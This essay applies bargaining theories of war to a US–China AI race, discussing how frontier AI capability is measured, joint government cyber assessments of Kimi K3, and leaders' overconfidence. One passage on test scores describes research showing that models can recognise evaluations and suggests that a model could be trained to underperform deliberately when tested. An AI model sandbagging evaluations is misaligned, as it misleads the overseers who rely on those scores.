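The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1996 that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the distribution of power. His argument depends on whether either country would do better by fighting than by keeping the present arrangement. Slantchev and Tarar call a country satisfied if its present share is at least as good as what it expects from war.

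Suppose that A and B each hold half of the good, fighting costs each of them 0.1, and they agree about A's chance of winning. If that chance is 0.5, each expects 0.4 from a war, so both are satisfied with their half. If it is 0.8, A expects 0.7 and has reason to demand more. But if A already held 0.8, neither country would have reason to fight. Both parity and preponderance are therefore safe when each country's share roughly matches its power, which contradicts both balance-of-power theory and Blainey's preference for preponderance.

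If everything else stayed the same, a growing AI lead would make the leading country the dissatisfied one. Suppose the United States gained a large lead that China recognised, while trade rules, alliances and influence in Asia did not change. The two countries would still have a bargaining range, but every arrangement in it would be better for the United States than the present one. Agreement would be easier in the sense that China would have more reason to make concessions.

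### Evidence from past disputes

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used a game like Slantchev and Tarar's, in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing what the other will accept. He combined it with a statistical analysis of militarised conflicts between states, and concluded that information asymmetries are greatest when two states are close to equal in power, and that this makes conflict more likely.

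This supports Blainey's view that unequal powers find it easier to agree on their relative strength. A simple example shows why that might be. Suppose a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined strength, and A's estimate of its own strength is 20 percent higher than B's estimate of A's strength. If B believes they are equally strong, B estimates A's chance of winning at 0.5 and A estimates it at about 0.545. If B believes A is nine times as strong, the estimates are 0.9 and about 0.915. The same error produces a disagreement about three times as large when B believes they are equal. Asymmetry can therefore make a mistake about strength less likely to eliminate the bargaining range, though it does not widen that range.

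Evidence of this kind depends on measuring power well. Political scientists' standard measure, the capability ratio, compares countries by resources such as population, industrial output and military spending. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that it predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which improved on the ratio by an order of magnitude.

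The capability ratio is a poor guide to who would win a war, so a study that uses it to identify parity may be grouping together countries whose chances of winning were quite different. This also helps explain how governments come to disagree, since two leaders could read the same figures on population and steel and still have little idea who would win.

Carroll and Kenkel then used their score to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues, and got a different result. According to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, conflict was most likely when the state with fewer benefits was much more powerful. This fits Powell's argument, since a strong state with a small share has the most to gain by force. It is less encouraging for the claim that a clear AI advantage makes agreement easier, because it suggests that a large and obvious advantage can be dangerous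 when the division of benefits does not yet reflect it.

*War Is in the Error Term* (1999) gives a reason to expect limited success from any such test. A sufficient explanation for war has to leave its outbreak partly random. If researchers could predict a war from public facts, the two governments could do the same and would have reason to settle. The remaining cause is something that at least one government did not know at the time, and researchers usually lack a measure of it too.

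Secret alliances are a partial exception, because historians can later find out what one government knew and its rival did not. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used them in 2016 to test the effect of mutual optimism and found that conflict was more likely when hidden allies gave both sides reason for confidence. Bismarck's treaty with Austria was a secret of this kind until he showed it to the ambassador.

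### An AI race as the no-deal outcome

The same model can describe a race in AI. Without a deal, the United States and China keep racing. The good is the wealth, security and influence that advanced AI will bring. pA is the share of it that the United States expects to win in a race, and pB is the share that China expects the United States to win. The formula uses only these expected shares, so it applies even if the race has no single winner. The costs are whatever racing brings that an agreement would avoid, including accidents with poorly tested systems, sabotage by the rival and loss of control.

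An AI lead differs from pA, because two governments could agree that the United States is eight months ahead today and still disagree about how the race will end.

Suppose the United States expects a share of 0.8, China expects the American share to be 0.5, and each expects to lose 0.1 by racing. The United States wants at least 0.7 and China will concede at most 0.6, so they keep racing. Now suppose both become convinced that they would each lose another 0.1 to accidents and loss of control. The United States will settle for 0.6 and China will concede 0.7, so a deal is possible even though neither has changed its mind about who is ahead. Their estimates can now differ by up to 0.4 and still allow a deal, compared with 0.2 before.

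A danger that could destroy the prize makes winning worth less. Suppose both governments believe that a race has some chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for either, and that an agreement would remove this risk. With the original estimates and costs of 0.1 each, a deal becomes possible once they put the chance of catastrophe at about 8 percent. Even if each were certain of winning the race, 40 percent would be enough. More realistically, an agreement would reduce the risk without removing it, since other countries and companies could still build dangerous systems, and both thresholds would then be higher.

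This works well only if both sides believe in the danger. If only the United States expects the extra cost of 0.1, the only possible deal gives it 0.6, which is the least it will accept and the most China will concede. If only China expects the extra cost, the only possible deal gives the United States 0.7. In each case, the more frightened country gets the worse terms. A government therefore has reason to hide how worried it is, and to suspect that its rival's warnings are an attempt to slow it down. McGuire's belief that Beijing uses safety dialogues to seek American technology is a related suspicion.

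In this example, a failed negotiation could become a possible deal in two ways. McGuire's approach is to persuade China that it cannot catch up. If China's estimate of the American share rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the bargaining range becomes 0.7 to 0.9. The other approach is to persuade both governments that racing is more dangerous than they thought, which gave a range of 0.6 to 0.7 in the earlier example. The United States would do better under the first approach and China under the second. China has good reason to distrust American evidence about the size of the lead, because believing it would mean accepting a smaller share. It has less reason to distrust evidence of an accident that could happen in its own laboratories.

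## Why a nation's frontier AI capability is hard to measure

Even if both governments sincerely wanted to compare their strength in AI, they would first have to decide what to compare. AI strength has at least five parts: the best model a country's companies sell, the best model they keep to themselves, the computing power in its data centres, the number of AI agents it can run at once, and its ability to turn all of this into military or economic strength. A country can lead in one part and trail in another.

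### What there is to measure

The best public models are the easiest to compare because outsiders can use them, but companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders don't know how much better those are. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that China operates models the public cannot use, and that the true capability gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

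Computing power limits what a country can train and run, but the same chips can produce very different results. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it claimed in *Kimi K3* (2026) that changes in design and training had made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. If that is right, anyone estimating the capability of Chinese models from the number of Chinese chips would have missed a large improvement.

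Nobody knows how much a given advantage in computing power is worth. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, all at OpenAI, asked whether a nation with ten times its adversary's computing power could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. It may not if AI improves gradually as computing power grows, but if AI improves abruptly at some threshold, even a small advantage could be decisive. In military planning, their example, some plans look attractive for several moves but fail later, and a side that can think far enough ahead to see this can set traps its opponent cannot avoid.

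The number of agents a country can run depends on how many chips are free and how much computing each agent needs. A weaker model running in ten times as many copies might do more useful work than a stronger one. A model's total number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computing it needs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time, according to kv.by's Russian-language report *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

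Pruet and colleagues proposed two measures that governments could track. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is how long computing power takes to become available after a government decides to use it for a national purpose. A country with many chips scattered among private companies might do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

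The hardest part to measure is how well a country turns AI into strength. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it. The Cipher Brief's article argues that this takes years, which makes a lead of a few months almost meaningless on the battlefield. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore. Those figures cover the civilian economy, but they show that the country with the best models need not be the quickest to use them.

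In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger argued that the military advantages of even much better AI are uncertain and easy to overstate. He doubted that it would bring easy victories, because armies make themselves unpredictable and a well-prepared defence is hard to break however clever the attacker is. In Ukraine, each side soon finds ways to counter the other's new drones, so an advantage depends partly on how quickly factories can replace what the army loses. He thought AI was most likely to outdo people at hacking, but noted that it has no reliable way into a system that is physically disconnected from outside networks.

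The governments in Fearon's account could in principle settle their disagreement by sharing secrets, but that would not help here because neither government knows how much military strength an AI lead provides. Goldstein makes a similar point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* about a conflict between people and AI systems, which would be unprecedented and involve new kinds of weapons.

### Why test scores mislead

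Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark becomes less useful once every good model can do most of it. In July, K3 and five rival models scored between 82.7 and 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model can work on a computer by typing commands. On the later Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 scored 13 percent and K3.1 Pro 65.7 percent. The older version had too little room left to show an improvement that large.

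METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, has a similar problem with its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. Above that level, METR can show that a model is very capable but not how much more capable it is than another.

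Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers during a task. The ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve without instructions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies, but a government that wanted to know what Astra could do at its best would care more about the higher one.

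The harness does not always matter this much. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with another. But evaluators cannot know how much difference the harness makes without trying both, and a rival government may not have the developer's best harness.

Safeguards also distort scores. In one of Moonshot's tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some requests, which the software automatically passed to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. The result listed for Fable therefore partly reflects Opus's answers.

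The choice of benchmark can change which country's model looks better. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE Marathon, a programming benchmark, but lost by 43.5 to 53.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Moonshot ran some of these tests itself, copied other scores from public rankings and used different harnesses for different models.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though less well than people. A developer that wanted to look weak could try to train a model to do badly whenever it noticed a test, although the finding does not show that models hide their abilities.

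### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The American and British governments tested K3 within a week of its release. Moonshot had claimed that K3 performed at the frontier across its tests, but admitted that it still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. The company described K3 as competitive with Fable 5 on one task, speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

Other accounts left out the admission. Fortune's headline was *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire said Moonshot had claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) was more careful, warning that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate K3's reliability in real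 work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They tested only hacking, for which Moonshot's announcement had given no scores. In ExploitBench, one of their two main tests, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and must turn each into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage it reaches, the last of which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

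K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached the last stage, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

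UK AISI and CAISI compared the models' overall hacking ability using a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed to compare people who take different exams. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On their scale, 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. K3's overall score has a wider margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas.

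Moonshot's claim and the governments' finding can both be true, because K3 could be near the frontier in programming and well behind it in hacking. McGuire said the assessment put K3 about six months behind American models in hacking. The assessment's text gives no figure in months, so a reader would have to work one out from the accompanying chart of American progress.

Chinese researchers can download K3 and repeat its tests, but they cannot repeat the tests of the American models under the same conditions. The two institutes switched off some of those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. For the American results, China would have to trust two governments, one of which wants China to believe that China is behind.

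The assessment also could not show how soon Moonshot would improve on K3. K3.1 Pro, the October successor to K3, is the same model with much more training on specific tasks. On Moonshot's internal test, which uses recently discovered flaws in Linux and other widely used software, K3 solved 33.3 percent and K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 percent. These figures are not comparable with the ExploitBench scores, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check them before it published the weights. If they are roughly right, the July assessment was out of date within three months.

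It is also hard to know where K3's ability came from. According to McGuire, the White House stated that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly taken from American models. He explained that developers take such data through distillation, which means sending another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and training their own model on the answers. If the accusation is true, K3's scores partly reflect access to American technology, and a government could not predict from any test of K3 what China could build without that access.

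### What outsiders can see without testing

Analysts can supplement the satellite images that Delaney mentioned with data on electricity use and chip purchases to estimate roughly how much computing a data centre can do. But a country's companies can also use chips abroad, as Moonshot allegedly did in Thailand, so counting the data centres in China would miss some of China's computing power. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

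Some important work may not need a large data centre. Pruet and colleagues warned that AI could make discoveries inside a small one, and that these would be essentially impossible to see from outside. Until now, scientific progress has needed many people and a lot of money, which has given rivals some idea of what was coming.

Published weights are much more informative, because anyone can test them for as long as they like and train them further to look for abilities that ordinary use does not reveal. But the published version may be weaker than the one the developer keeps. Before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot removed material about cybersecurity from its training, saying that open models should not expand offensive hacking capabilities. This reduced the model's score on the company's internal test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. Moonshot disclosed the difference, but another developer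 might not.

Draft Chinese rules could make the published versions even less representative. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the rules would ban exports of AI with powerful hacking capabilities. Developers would need a licence to export models that have at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 calculations to train, or rank in the top ten on a leaderboard.

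The effect of China's proposed AI export controls will depend on how officials apply them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports could receive automatic licences. The controls would not cover use through apps and websites, as Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, so foreigners could still test many models without the weights. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was available to download as *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* in early November, while the ministries were still collecting comments.

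Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this requirement as a way for Beijing to collect better data before deciding what to license. Chinese officials would then know more about their own industry, while Americans might know less about it.

Incidents also provide evidence. If an AI agent breaks into a well-defended system, the attack proves that some model is at least that capable. But investigators have to find out whose model it was and how much people helped it, and they learn only about attacks that someone detected.

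### Is AI easier to gauge than a secret weapon?

A government can often use its rival's newest commercial AI model, whereas it can't buy its rival's newest missile. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, but Chinese developers must have some access, because the distillation that McGuire described would be impossible without it. Companies also have a reason to publicise what their models can do, because they need customers. Officials in both capitals can look up the same index of models, compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Within days of K3.1 Pro's release, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had passed GPT-6 Astra on this index. It scored 55, three points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

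Frequent releases also let officials correct their mistakes. The diplomats Blainey describes could overestimate their country's strength for years before a war proved them wrong. An official who underestimated Chinese programming models in June could revise that estimate after K3 came out in July and again after K3.1 Pro in October.

Pruet and colleagues add that models tend to improve at mathematics, programming, writing and other tasks at about the same time. If that holds, a few good tests of a public model would reveal a lot about its general ability. But they also describe "spiky" AI that has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cybersecurity. K3 was uneven in the opposite direction, since it scored close to the best American models in programming but was much weaker at hacking.

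The argument that models are easy to gauge is persuasive for the general ability of products on sale. It is weaker for hacking and other military uses, where developers add safeguards, remove training data or keep the strongest version to themselves. These abilities would also matter most to a government deciding whether to accept limits.

### Reasons to hide strength and reasons to show it

Green and Long studied a similar choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020): whether governments should reveal military capabilities they developed in secret. Revealing one can impress a rival, but the rival may find a way to counter it. They argued that the decision depends on how unique the capability is and how the rival is likely to respond. A government loses less by revealing a capability if it has another way to do the same thing, or if its rival could do little about it.

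By this logic, a country can safely reveal that its models are good at mathematics, since a rival cannot counter that quickly. It would lose more by revealing its best hacking methods, because the rival could then defend against them. An AI lead could therefore be easiest to prove in the areas where it threatens rivals least.

Looking strong can also prompt a rival to impose restrictions. After K3 appeared, McGuire argued for cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Moonshot wanted customers and investors to notice K3, but Chinese officials might have preferred a quieter release. For American officials who want China to recognise the US lead, the best evidence may be models they would rather keep secret.

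Inspections could provide evidence that announcements cannot, but they can also weaken the country that allows them. Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it threatens the country's security. Sometimes no arrangement does both, and the two sides keep arming even though a deal would save them money. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

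Missile forces are easier to measure than AI capability. During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count long-range missile silos. Silos took a long time to build and stayed in place, so a count remained accurate for a while, and the other side could not use it to copy the missiles. Satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and the two countries later agreed to on-site inspections.

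An AI model is a set of numbers that a developer can quickly copy to another building and run on as many chips as it has. It can also improve without any visible construction, as K3 did when it became K3.1 Pro. Giving inspectors full access to a model's weights would best prove a country's lead, but it could also end that lead because, unlike missile inspectors, they could leave with a copy of what they inspected.

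### What both sides could learn

Data centres are the closest equivalent to missile silos. The United States and China could improve their estimates of each other's computing power by exchanging figures on chips, electricity use and locations, including sites abroad, and checking them against satellite images and sales records. Each side would give up much less than if it opened its models to inspection. The exchange could show which country can run more agents, but not how good those agents are.

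Most of the disagreement about public models comes from how people test them. The two governments could agree on the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and whether safeguards are on. Exchanging evaluation methods, as Bessent suggested in November, would be a start. Officials could still disagree about which abilities matter most, but they would no longer be comparing scores from different test setups, such as Astra's 62.7 and 99.9.

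Joint testing could also cover unreleased models. Each developer would run its own model on its own computers, using tasks supplied by the other country, while officials from both countries watched. Only the scores would leave the building. A test built on known flaws, such as ExploitBench, would let a country demonstrate hacking ability without revealing any new flaws it had found. A few hundred answers would also be of little use for distillation, which takes hundreds of thousands. The officials would still have to make sure that the model was producing the answers without human help, and neither country has much experience giving the other this kind of access.

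A test of the models a country submits can show only its minimum capability, because the country can do badly on purpose or hold back its best model. The United States might persuade China that American models are very strong, but China could not prove that it had no stronger models than the ones it submitted. American officials would have to rely on their own estimate of Chinese capability, and the two sides might still disagree about the gap.

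That limitation matters more for a treaty than for a demonstration of strength. To show that it was complying with an agreement to limit development, a government would have to prove that no laboratory in the country had exceeded the agreed limit. Joint tests of the models it chose to present could not prove this, and a search thorough enough to do so would run into the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described.

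AI could eventually make secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues suggested that it might infer protected information from public sources, or rediscover a technical secret without stealing it. They recalled that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, now a basis of secure internet communication, and kept it secret for years before others described it openly. If AI shortened that kind of delay, each government could learn more about its rival's methods. But AI might also help each government conceal its own work, and a country ahead in AI would probably benefit first.

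No joint test would show how much an AI lead is worth in a war or in the economy. Military exercises and smaller conflicts would provide some evidence, as the war in Ukraine has for drones, but only about systems the armed forces had already adopted. The two governments could therefore agree on every benchmark score and still expect very different shares of the gains from a race.

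## Overconfidence and motivated misjudgement of relative power

Two governments with the same evidence about AI could still interpret it differently. The fully rational governments in Fearon's model would reach the same conclusion, but real leaders are prone to the nationalist moods and wishful thinking that Blainey described.

A Chinese official might disagree with the July assessment of Kimi K3, which put the model well behind the best American ones at hacking, because he knows of a stronger Chinese model that nobody has released. He might know of no such model but trust his own judgement too much, which is overconfidence. Or he might have promised his superiors that China would catch up, and decide that the test was unfair because his policy depends on that, which is a motivated belief.

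Better measurement removes only the disagreement that comes from different information. If a joint test covered the unreleased model, the American and Chinese officials would see the same scores. An overconfident official would also be too sure of what the new scores meant, because he lacks a record of how often he has been wrong. An official with a motivated belief will look for a flaw in each new test, and he will usually find one because results depend on the harness, the safeguards and the choice of tasks.

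In the summer of 1941, months before the attack on the United States, the Japanese government's Total War Research Institute had a group of young officials simulate the war, and they concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo Hideki, then the war minister, replied that a desk exercise was not a war and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either. Outsiders can also mistake a leader's stance for what he believes. Stalin, for example, belittled the atomic bomb in public while his scientists worked on one.

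### Experiments on overconfidence

In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested whether overconfident people are quicker to attack. They asked 200 volunteers to lead imaginary countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, each volunteer predicted their rank among the 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, but the players on average ranked themselves higher. The most overconfident players were more likely to attack, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

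The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so an aggressive temperament could have produced both the high predictions and the attacks. The players also risked very little. A head of government has advisers, intelligence reports and much more to lose, and might judge more carefully.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that officials were overconfident. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them at the career stage when an officer becomes a colonel. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and when they were completely certain they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

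Friedman scored the officials with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. They could tell likely statements from unlikely ones, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit. Men and women were both overconfident, so replacing male officials with female ones would not remove the problem, whatever the wargame showed about the sexes.

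In another part of the survey, Friedman asked half the officials a question and the other half its opposite, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. Officials tend to overestimate the probability of whichever possibility they are asked about. If two rival governments each ask their staff "Can we win?", the two estimates could therefore add up to more than 100 percent even if both staffs have the same facts. An excess of 10 percentage points would be a disagreement of 0.1 in the bargaining formula. If fighting costs each side 0.1, that disagreement would not block a deal on its own, but it would use up half the room for one.

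These were quick survey answers, and the officials were not judging their own countries' prospects in a war. Results from studies of written intelligence work are more mixed. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates on the spread of nuclear weapons began overconfident and improved over time. Careful written analysis may therefore correct much of the bias, but leaders do not always wait for it. Friedman cites the Bush administration, which invaded Iraq on the intuition that its army could easily stabilise the country. McDermott (2026), one of the researchers behind the wargame, warned that new weapons, including those that use AI, add to time pressure and the risk of misperception.

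Friedman also tested a remedy by having a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading, before the survey, that earlier participants had been overconfident. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read this. That is a large improvement for so short an exercise, but they still scored worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. Warnings can also backfire. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes an experiment in which people who learned about overconfidence did much better in simulated negotiations, and another in which people who learned about a different bias, the tendency to explain others' behaviour by their character, showed more of it afterwards.

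### Why overconfidence might persist

Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler offered an evolutionary explanation in 2011. In their model, two individuals want the same resource, and each claims it if it thinks itself the stronger. If only one claims it, that individual takes it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger wins. Overconfident individuals lose some fights, but they also collect resources that more cautious rivals never claim. The population tends to become overconfident as long as the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

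If the resource is worth 10 and each side loses 2 by fighting, claiming it brings an expected gain whenever the chance of winning is above 20 percent, even against a rival who is sure to fight. An individual that judges its strength accurately and claims only when it is probably the stronger passes up every contest in which its chance of winning is between 20 and 50 percent. An overconfident individual enters some of those contests.

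The result depends on the rule that individuals claim only when they think they are stronger. Someone who weighed the chance of winning against the harm from fighting would enter the same contests without overestimating their own strength. The explanation also becomes weaker as the harm from fighting grows relative to the prize, and a war between nuclear powers is about as destructive as fighting gets. At most, the model shows why people might have inherited a bias that now harms them.

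### Misjudgement before real wars

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, found that before each major war since 1740 there was some degree of unfounded optimism about which side was stronger. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, quotes this finding and lists cases from the Second World War. Germany's three main European opponents all underestimated its power, Germany underestimated Britain and the Soviet Union, and Japan underestimated the United States.

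A survey of wars in the New Left Review compares leaders' hopes with the results and finds that most European rulers who started wars between 1400 and 1940 lost them. In nineteenth-century Latin America, countries that started wars lost six and won two, and all eight leaders responsible lost office. Later leaders learned from this and started fewer wars. The main exceptions were conquests of much weaker opponents, so a very unequal balance of power has often tempted the stronger side to attack, and it was right to expect success.

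Like Blainey's examples, Van Evera's finding leaves out optimistic governments that stayed at peace. A defeat also does not prove that the decision to fight was overconfident, because a ruler who correctly puts his chances of winning at 60 percent will lose four times in ten.

Leaders can also misread a rival's intentions even when they judge its strength correctly. Jervis (1988) concentrated on this kind of error, in which a government attributes a rival's behaviour to ambition when the rival is reacting to its situation, or the other way round. For much of the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler's demands as grievances over the peace of 1919 that concessions could satisfy. An accurate count of German aircraft would not have corrected this mistake. Washington could likewise measure the AI gap perfectly and still not know whether Beijing wants strong AI to dominate others or to avoid domination.

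### The strategist's curse

Governments could go to war because they overestimate themselves, even if their estimates are accurate on average. Dan Altman called this the strategist's curse in 2015, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the one that most overestimates the oil is likely to bid highest, so the winner tends to pay too much. Similarly, the governments that choose to fight are disproportionately those that overrated their chances.

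Suppose 900 governments each have a true 50 percent chance of winning a war. A third of them estimate it correctly, a third put it at 30 percent and a third at 70 percent, so their estimates are right on average. If a government attacks only when it thinks its chance is at least 60 percent, 300 of them attack, and all 300 have overestimated their chances by 20 points. The effect is stronger if each government has its generals draw up three plans and picks the one that looks most promising. If the errors in the three plans are independent, about 630 governments will have at least one plan whose chance of success is overestimated at 70 percent.

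The same errors can also block a bargain. Suppose these governments are paired at random, each has the same three possible estimates, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. No deal is possible when both put their own chance of winning at 70 percent, which happens in one pair in nine. No government in this example is biased, so the wars come entirely from chance errors in their estimates.

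Better measurement does help here. If the errors were 10 points instead of 20, every pair would have a deal available. Governments could also correct for the curse as experienced bidders do, by marking down any plan that looks unusually good. That may not be enough, because Friedman's officials were overconfident even before anyone had selected the boldest among them.

Similarly, the country that refuses limits on AI development is likely to be the one that has most overrated its chances in a race or most underrated the danger. Even if Washington and Beijing each had good analysts and a reasonable average estimate, one overoptimistic president or adviser could still prevent an agreement.

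### When the leader overrates its rival

The evidence so far concerns governments that overrate themselves, but in American debates about AI, the more common worry is that China is catching up. Johnson and Tierney (2019) argue in *Bad World* that people give more weight to bad news than to good, which leads governments to exaggerate threats. In 2011, they had argued that leaders become overconfident once they feel committed to war. A government could therefore overrate its rival during years of peacetime competition and underrate it when war is about to begin.

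Some American officials have rated Chinese models higher than test results justified. Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, as saying that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the network attack that UK AISI and CAISI simulated, GLM-5.2 got less than half as far as the best American models. Sacks may have meant ordinary use, where the gap was probably smaller, but someone who heard only his remark would have thought the United States had no lead.

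Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He warned that if the United States and other democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, to give democracies "the breathing room" to slow down.

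If the United States leads by eight months and safety work takes six, it can do the work and stay ahead. Export controls that extend the lead to 18 months would allow more safety work. This reasoning assumes that Chinese progress would continue at about the same speed while American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that assumption, because Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American releases and a slowdown would give them less to learn from.

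Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied that nobody says how large the lead has to be. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was enough. She concludes that the obstacle is anxiety about China more than China's capability, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any slowdown.

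Her conversations are only anecdotes, but Trump's position fits them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports him saying that the United States was ahead but could not risk slowing down, because "whoever wins AI wins". His conclusion from the US lead is the opposite of Amodei's.

Qian examines the advantages cited by people who say China is about to catch up. On talent, they mention well-known researchers who returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American laboratories, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff. This is good evidence that China is not draining American laboratories of researchers, though the headcount is less informative because DeepSeek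 built competitive models with its small staff.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and running AI takes a lot of electricity. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China has less per person than the United States, but neither fact shows how much is available for new data centres. Her stronger argument is that electricity is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, and China is short of both.

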